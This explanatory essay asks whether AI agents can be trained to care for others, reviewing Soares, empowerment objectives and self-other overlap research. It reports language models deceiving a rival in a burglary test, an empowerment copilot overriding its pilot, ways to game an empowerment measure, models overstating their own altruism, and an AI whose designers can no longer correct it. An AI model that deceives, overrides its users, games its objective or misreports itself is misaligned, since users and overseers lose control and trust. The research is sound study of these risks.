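People often care for those who will never repay them, such as animals and strangers' children. Some researchers hope that an AI would come to do the same if it were trained among other agents and rewarded for treating them well. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares (2022) argues that this is unlikely.

On his account, kindness spread among our ancestors presumably because it helped them form alliances and so leave more children. But an agent can win allies without caring about them, for example by building a record of honesty or letting others see how it thinks. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment already cooperate with each other through reciprocity alone, so they have no reason to continue once a partner has nothing to offer.

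Even an agent that adopts some of its partners' aims has to settle many details, such as how much weight to give those aims, how long to be patient, and what counts as cheating. Humans settled these details under the particular conditions of their evolution. A different mind could settle them differently and end up with something people wouldn't recognize as kindness.

Soares also suspects that empathy depends on a shortcut in the human brain. A brain that can model itself can reuse the same machinery to model other brains, so imagining someone else's pain produces something like pain. An AI with a different design may have no such shortcut. Finally, an agent that reflects on its values may discard its kindness. If it notices that it cares only about people in front of its camera, it could extend that concern to everyone or drop it, and small differences in how it reasons could determine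 which.

These are arguments from plausibility. One reply objects that nobody knows how our ancestors formed better alliances, so parts of kindness may have been essential to forming them. But most replies agree that kindness won't appear by default, and argue that designers could build it in.

Steven Byrnes, who was working mainly on the innate drives behind human social instincts, agrees that rerunning something like evolution among cooperating AIs is a bad plan. He also opposes copying those drives exactly, since they may depend on having a human body and growing up in a human family. He argues that designers who understood the drives could adapt them and better predict what an AI with given drives would come to want.

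Another commenter argues that if empathy depends on modelling others with the same circuits as oneself, designers should build AI that way. On the point about reflection, the commenter replies that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would try to avoid changes it could foresee removing its altruism. The commenter concedes that making a value take hold this firmly is probably difficult. The replies therefore rely on design instead of training, and they offer research plans rather than a working agent.

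### Valuing other people's options for their own sake

Jacob Cannell answered Soares that an AI might not need to learn human values at all. He proposes that it maximize other people's empowerment as an end in itself, so that the people it helps need not offer anything back. His argument runs as follows:

1. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. Agents with very different goals therefore start with similar plans, which researchers call instrumental convergence.
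2. Empowerment measures this general ability to affect the future. A plan that maximizes a person's empowerment should therefore be close to the best plan for that person's long-term goals, whatever they are.
3. A highly capable AI will need to estimate its own empowerment, and will have a model of the world that includes itself and others.
4. Designers can therefore turn a selfish AI into an altruistic one by applying the same estimate to other people instead of to the AI.

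A critic points out that the fourth step could be false even if the first three are true. Cannell concedes that the argument also implies a selfish AI and an altruistic one will look alike at first, because nearly all capable agents would start with similar plans. He suggests testing them in closed simulations, where the difference might show earlier.

The second step holds only for the long term, because using an option usually means giving it up. In the giving game, a B that has saved 3 units has 2 bits of options. If B spends them all on dinner, it has 0 bits, so a helper that values only B's bits would prefer that B not eat. Cannell proposes using empowerment for people's long-term interests and learned human values for their short-term ones.

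Du and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested AvE, their empowerment method, as a copilot in a spacecraft-landing game. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing would have left fewer options. Cannell replies that the game is too short, and that a copilot that considered the limited fuel and the pilot's life after the mission would land. That may well be right for the spacecraft, but looking further ahead also strengthens the case for never spending savings. The designer has to choose how far ahead the AI looks, and can't choose well without knowing something about what people want their options for.

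Some people also want to give up options permanently. A terminally ill person who chooses assisted dying, which several countries allow, gives up all of them. Cannell expects any well-aligned AI to prevent suicide by removing the suffering that leads to it, but that does not help a person whose suffering nobody can remove.

An AI could also increase people's ability to reach their goals by changing the people. In the discussion of *Niceness is unnatural*, a critic argued that the easiest way to empower someone is to make them much smarter, which could alter their goals. Cannell replied that a powerful AI would find it easier to improve itself and act on the person's behalf. The critic accepted this and agreed that "empower this person" may be an easier objective to train than "do what this person truly wants", but warned that training could produce an AI that does whatever earns reward during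 training and pursues something else afterwards.

An AI can also game the measure. In one critic's example, the AI puts a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions then have enormous influence, but they can't use it to get what they want. A smaller version has eight buttons that lead to eight different rooms. If the AI keeps changing which button leads where without telling the person, the buttons still carry 3 bits, but the person reaches the room they want only one time in eight. Heitzig and Potham's measure falls in this case because it depends on how likely the person is to attain each goal. With ζ = 2, it is 3 bits when the person knows where each button leads and −3 bits when they don't.

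Cannell recognizes a related problem with the original definition of empowerment. Some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone with an internet connection control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the definition counts that money as within everyone's reach, even though nobody can work out the sequence. He concludes that a usable definition has to model what an agent can realistically compute.

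### Finding the agents to care about

Before an AI can value other agents' options, it has to identify which things in the world are agents. Most experiments avoid this problem by telling the AI which agents to help. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) gives a system only observations of its surroundings and uses an already trained agent as the system's model of what agents are like. The system tries to predict what happens next by assuming that a similar agent, with its own view of the world and its own preferences, is acting.

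They tested this on a 15-by-15 grid. The system started with the networks of an agent trained to collect food. It then watched a different agent head for the lower-left edge while a decoy moved at random. It was not told which was which. Its score then depended on playing the edge game itself, using what it had learned from watching. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk and came close to the agent it had watched.

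Kuhn and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They compared the system with a random walk and with the original agent, but not with a system that started from scratch, so the test doesn't show how much the food collector's experience helped. Both agents also had the same design, and the researchers have not tested how well the method works on agents that differ more from the system's own starting point. That case matters when one agent is far more capable than the rest, because an AI that recognizes agents by their resemblance to itself could overlook the ones most in need of its concern.

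The system also has no stake in what happens to the agent it finds. The researchers plan to later combine the two agents' policies into a joint policy, which would require deciding how much weight to give each.

### Training a model to represent itself and others alike

Soares's suspicion about empathy suggests trying to give an AI the overlap between self and other that human brains may have. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried this with three language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They cite studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits showed less.

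In their main test, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. Both want to steal the same expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks. The researchers count it as deception if the model sends Bob to the room with the cheap object. They trained the models as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in who is involved. In one, the model wants to steal an object and recommends a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model recommends a room to Bob.
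2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, at one chosen layer.
3. Adjust the model to make the two sets of activations more similar.

The training never scores the model's answers. The table shows how often the models deceived Bob, averaged over five training runs. The last two columns come from scenarios that the researchers did not use in training. Before training, all three models deceived Bob at least 98 percent of the time in those scenarios.

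| Model | Before | Told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys, 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

The effect is large and carries over well in the two bigger models, but not in the smallest. General ability fell slightly in the bigger two. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When they and Bob had seen an object in different places, they correctly said at least 95 percent of the time where Bob thought it was.

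It is less clear that overlap caused the change. In Gemma, deception almost disappeared, but the average distance between self and other activations stayed at 0.527 in the layers the researchers measured first. They then measured the attention layers, where the distance had fallen from 11 to 7.67. They didn't compare the method with ordinary training on honest answers. Vaiana replied to such criticism that the paper was meant to show that the method can remove deception under the paper's test conditions, not that it works better than other methods.

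Honesty towards Bob is also a poor test of concern. The prompt tells the model to keep the object from others, yet the trained model tells a rival where to find it. This resembles an agent in the giving game that gives to everyone, including those who exploit it. Overlap could also misdirect help. If a person wants coffee, the AI should bring them coffee, but an AI that represented the person's wishes as its own might get itself a cup. Kuhn and colleagues, who took inspiration from the method, call it mainly intuition-driven and note that it relies on correctly locating the model's representations of itself and others.

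A second experiment bears more directly on whether the trait lasts. In a simple game, a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the real goal, and a red agent follows it. Carauleanu and colleagues first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the fake landmark. They then trained the blue agent for another 10,000 episodes with the same reward, but also trained its activations with the red agent in view to resemble those with the red agent out of sight. Afterward, the blue agent behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

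The overlap therefore persisted despite a reward for deception. But the researchers applied the overlap training throughout, and did not test whether the blue agent would return to deceiving if training continued with the reward alone. The result shows that designers can maintain the trait against an incentive, but not that it would last without the overlap training.

### Two ways to keep concern in place

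An agent's concern can last because the agent gains by it, or because its designers maintain it whether or not it pays.

The first requires someone who treats caring agents better and has enough to offer them. If B is too weak, a third party could fill this role. Other capable agents might refuse to deal with an A that neglects B, but they would need their own reason to care how A treats B. People could also protect themselves by choosing which agents to run and copy, even if they have nothing to offer the agents in trade. A company that counts its customers' gains as well as its own would then keep the caring agents. This protection lasts only while people can still choose which agents to run and copy.

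If concern for others doesn't benefit an agent, designers have to instill it, check for it and preserve it through later training. A model's description of itself is a poor check. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 language models rated their own altruism at 77.5 percent on average but behaved altruistically 65.6 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89 percent but behaved altruistically 56 percent of the time. Examining a model's internals may work better. In the landmark game, the degree of overlap perfectly distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones once the researchers averaged it over at least 500 episodes. But designers who train a model to have high overlap can no longer treat high overlap as independent evidence of honesty.

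Caring agents also give up resources when they help others who cannot reciprocate. Suppose two developers start with equal shares of a market. One has caring agents and grows by 9 percent a year, while the other has selfish agents and grows by 10 percent. After 50 years, the caring developer's share has fallen from 50 to 39 percent. If it instead grows by only 5 percent a year, its share falls to 9 percent. A developer can therefore sustain mild generosity for a long time, but one whose agents are much more generous will soon lose out to competitors or remove the generosity to keep up.

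If developers would all like AI to be caring, but each loses business by making its own agents caring, they are in a giving game with one another. Unlike the people their agents might neglect, developers are strong enough to reciprocate. Each could keep its agents caring on condition that the others do the same, or they could all accept a binding rule. Both arrangements require checking whether a rival's agents are still caring, which is hard for a developer to establish even about its own agents.

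Relying on designers to maintain an AI's concern for others also assumes that the designers remain in control. If an AI becomes far more capable than everyone else, its designers can no longer reciprocate either, and they may be unable to correct it. Its concern would then last only if the AI wanted to keep it. As a step towards testing whether it would, Carauleanu and colleagues leave to future work trying their method on models that hide their intentions over long periods.
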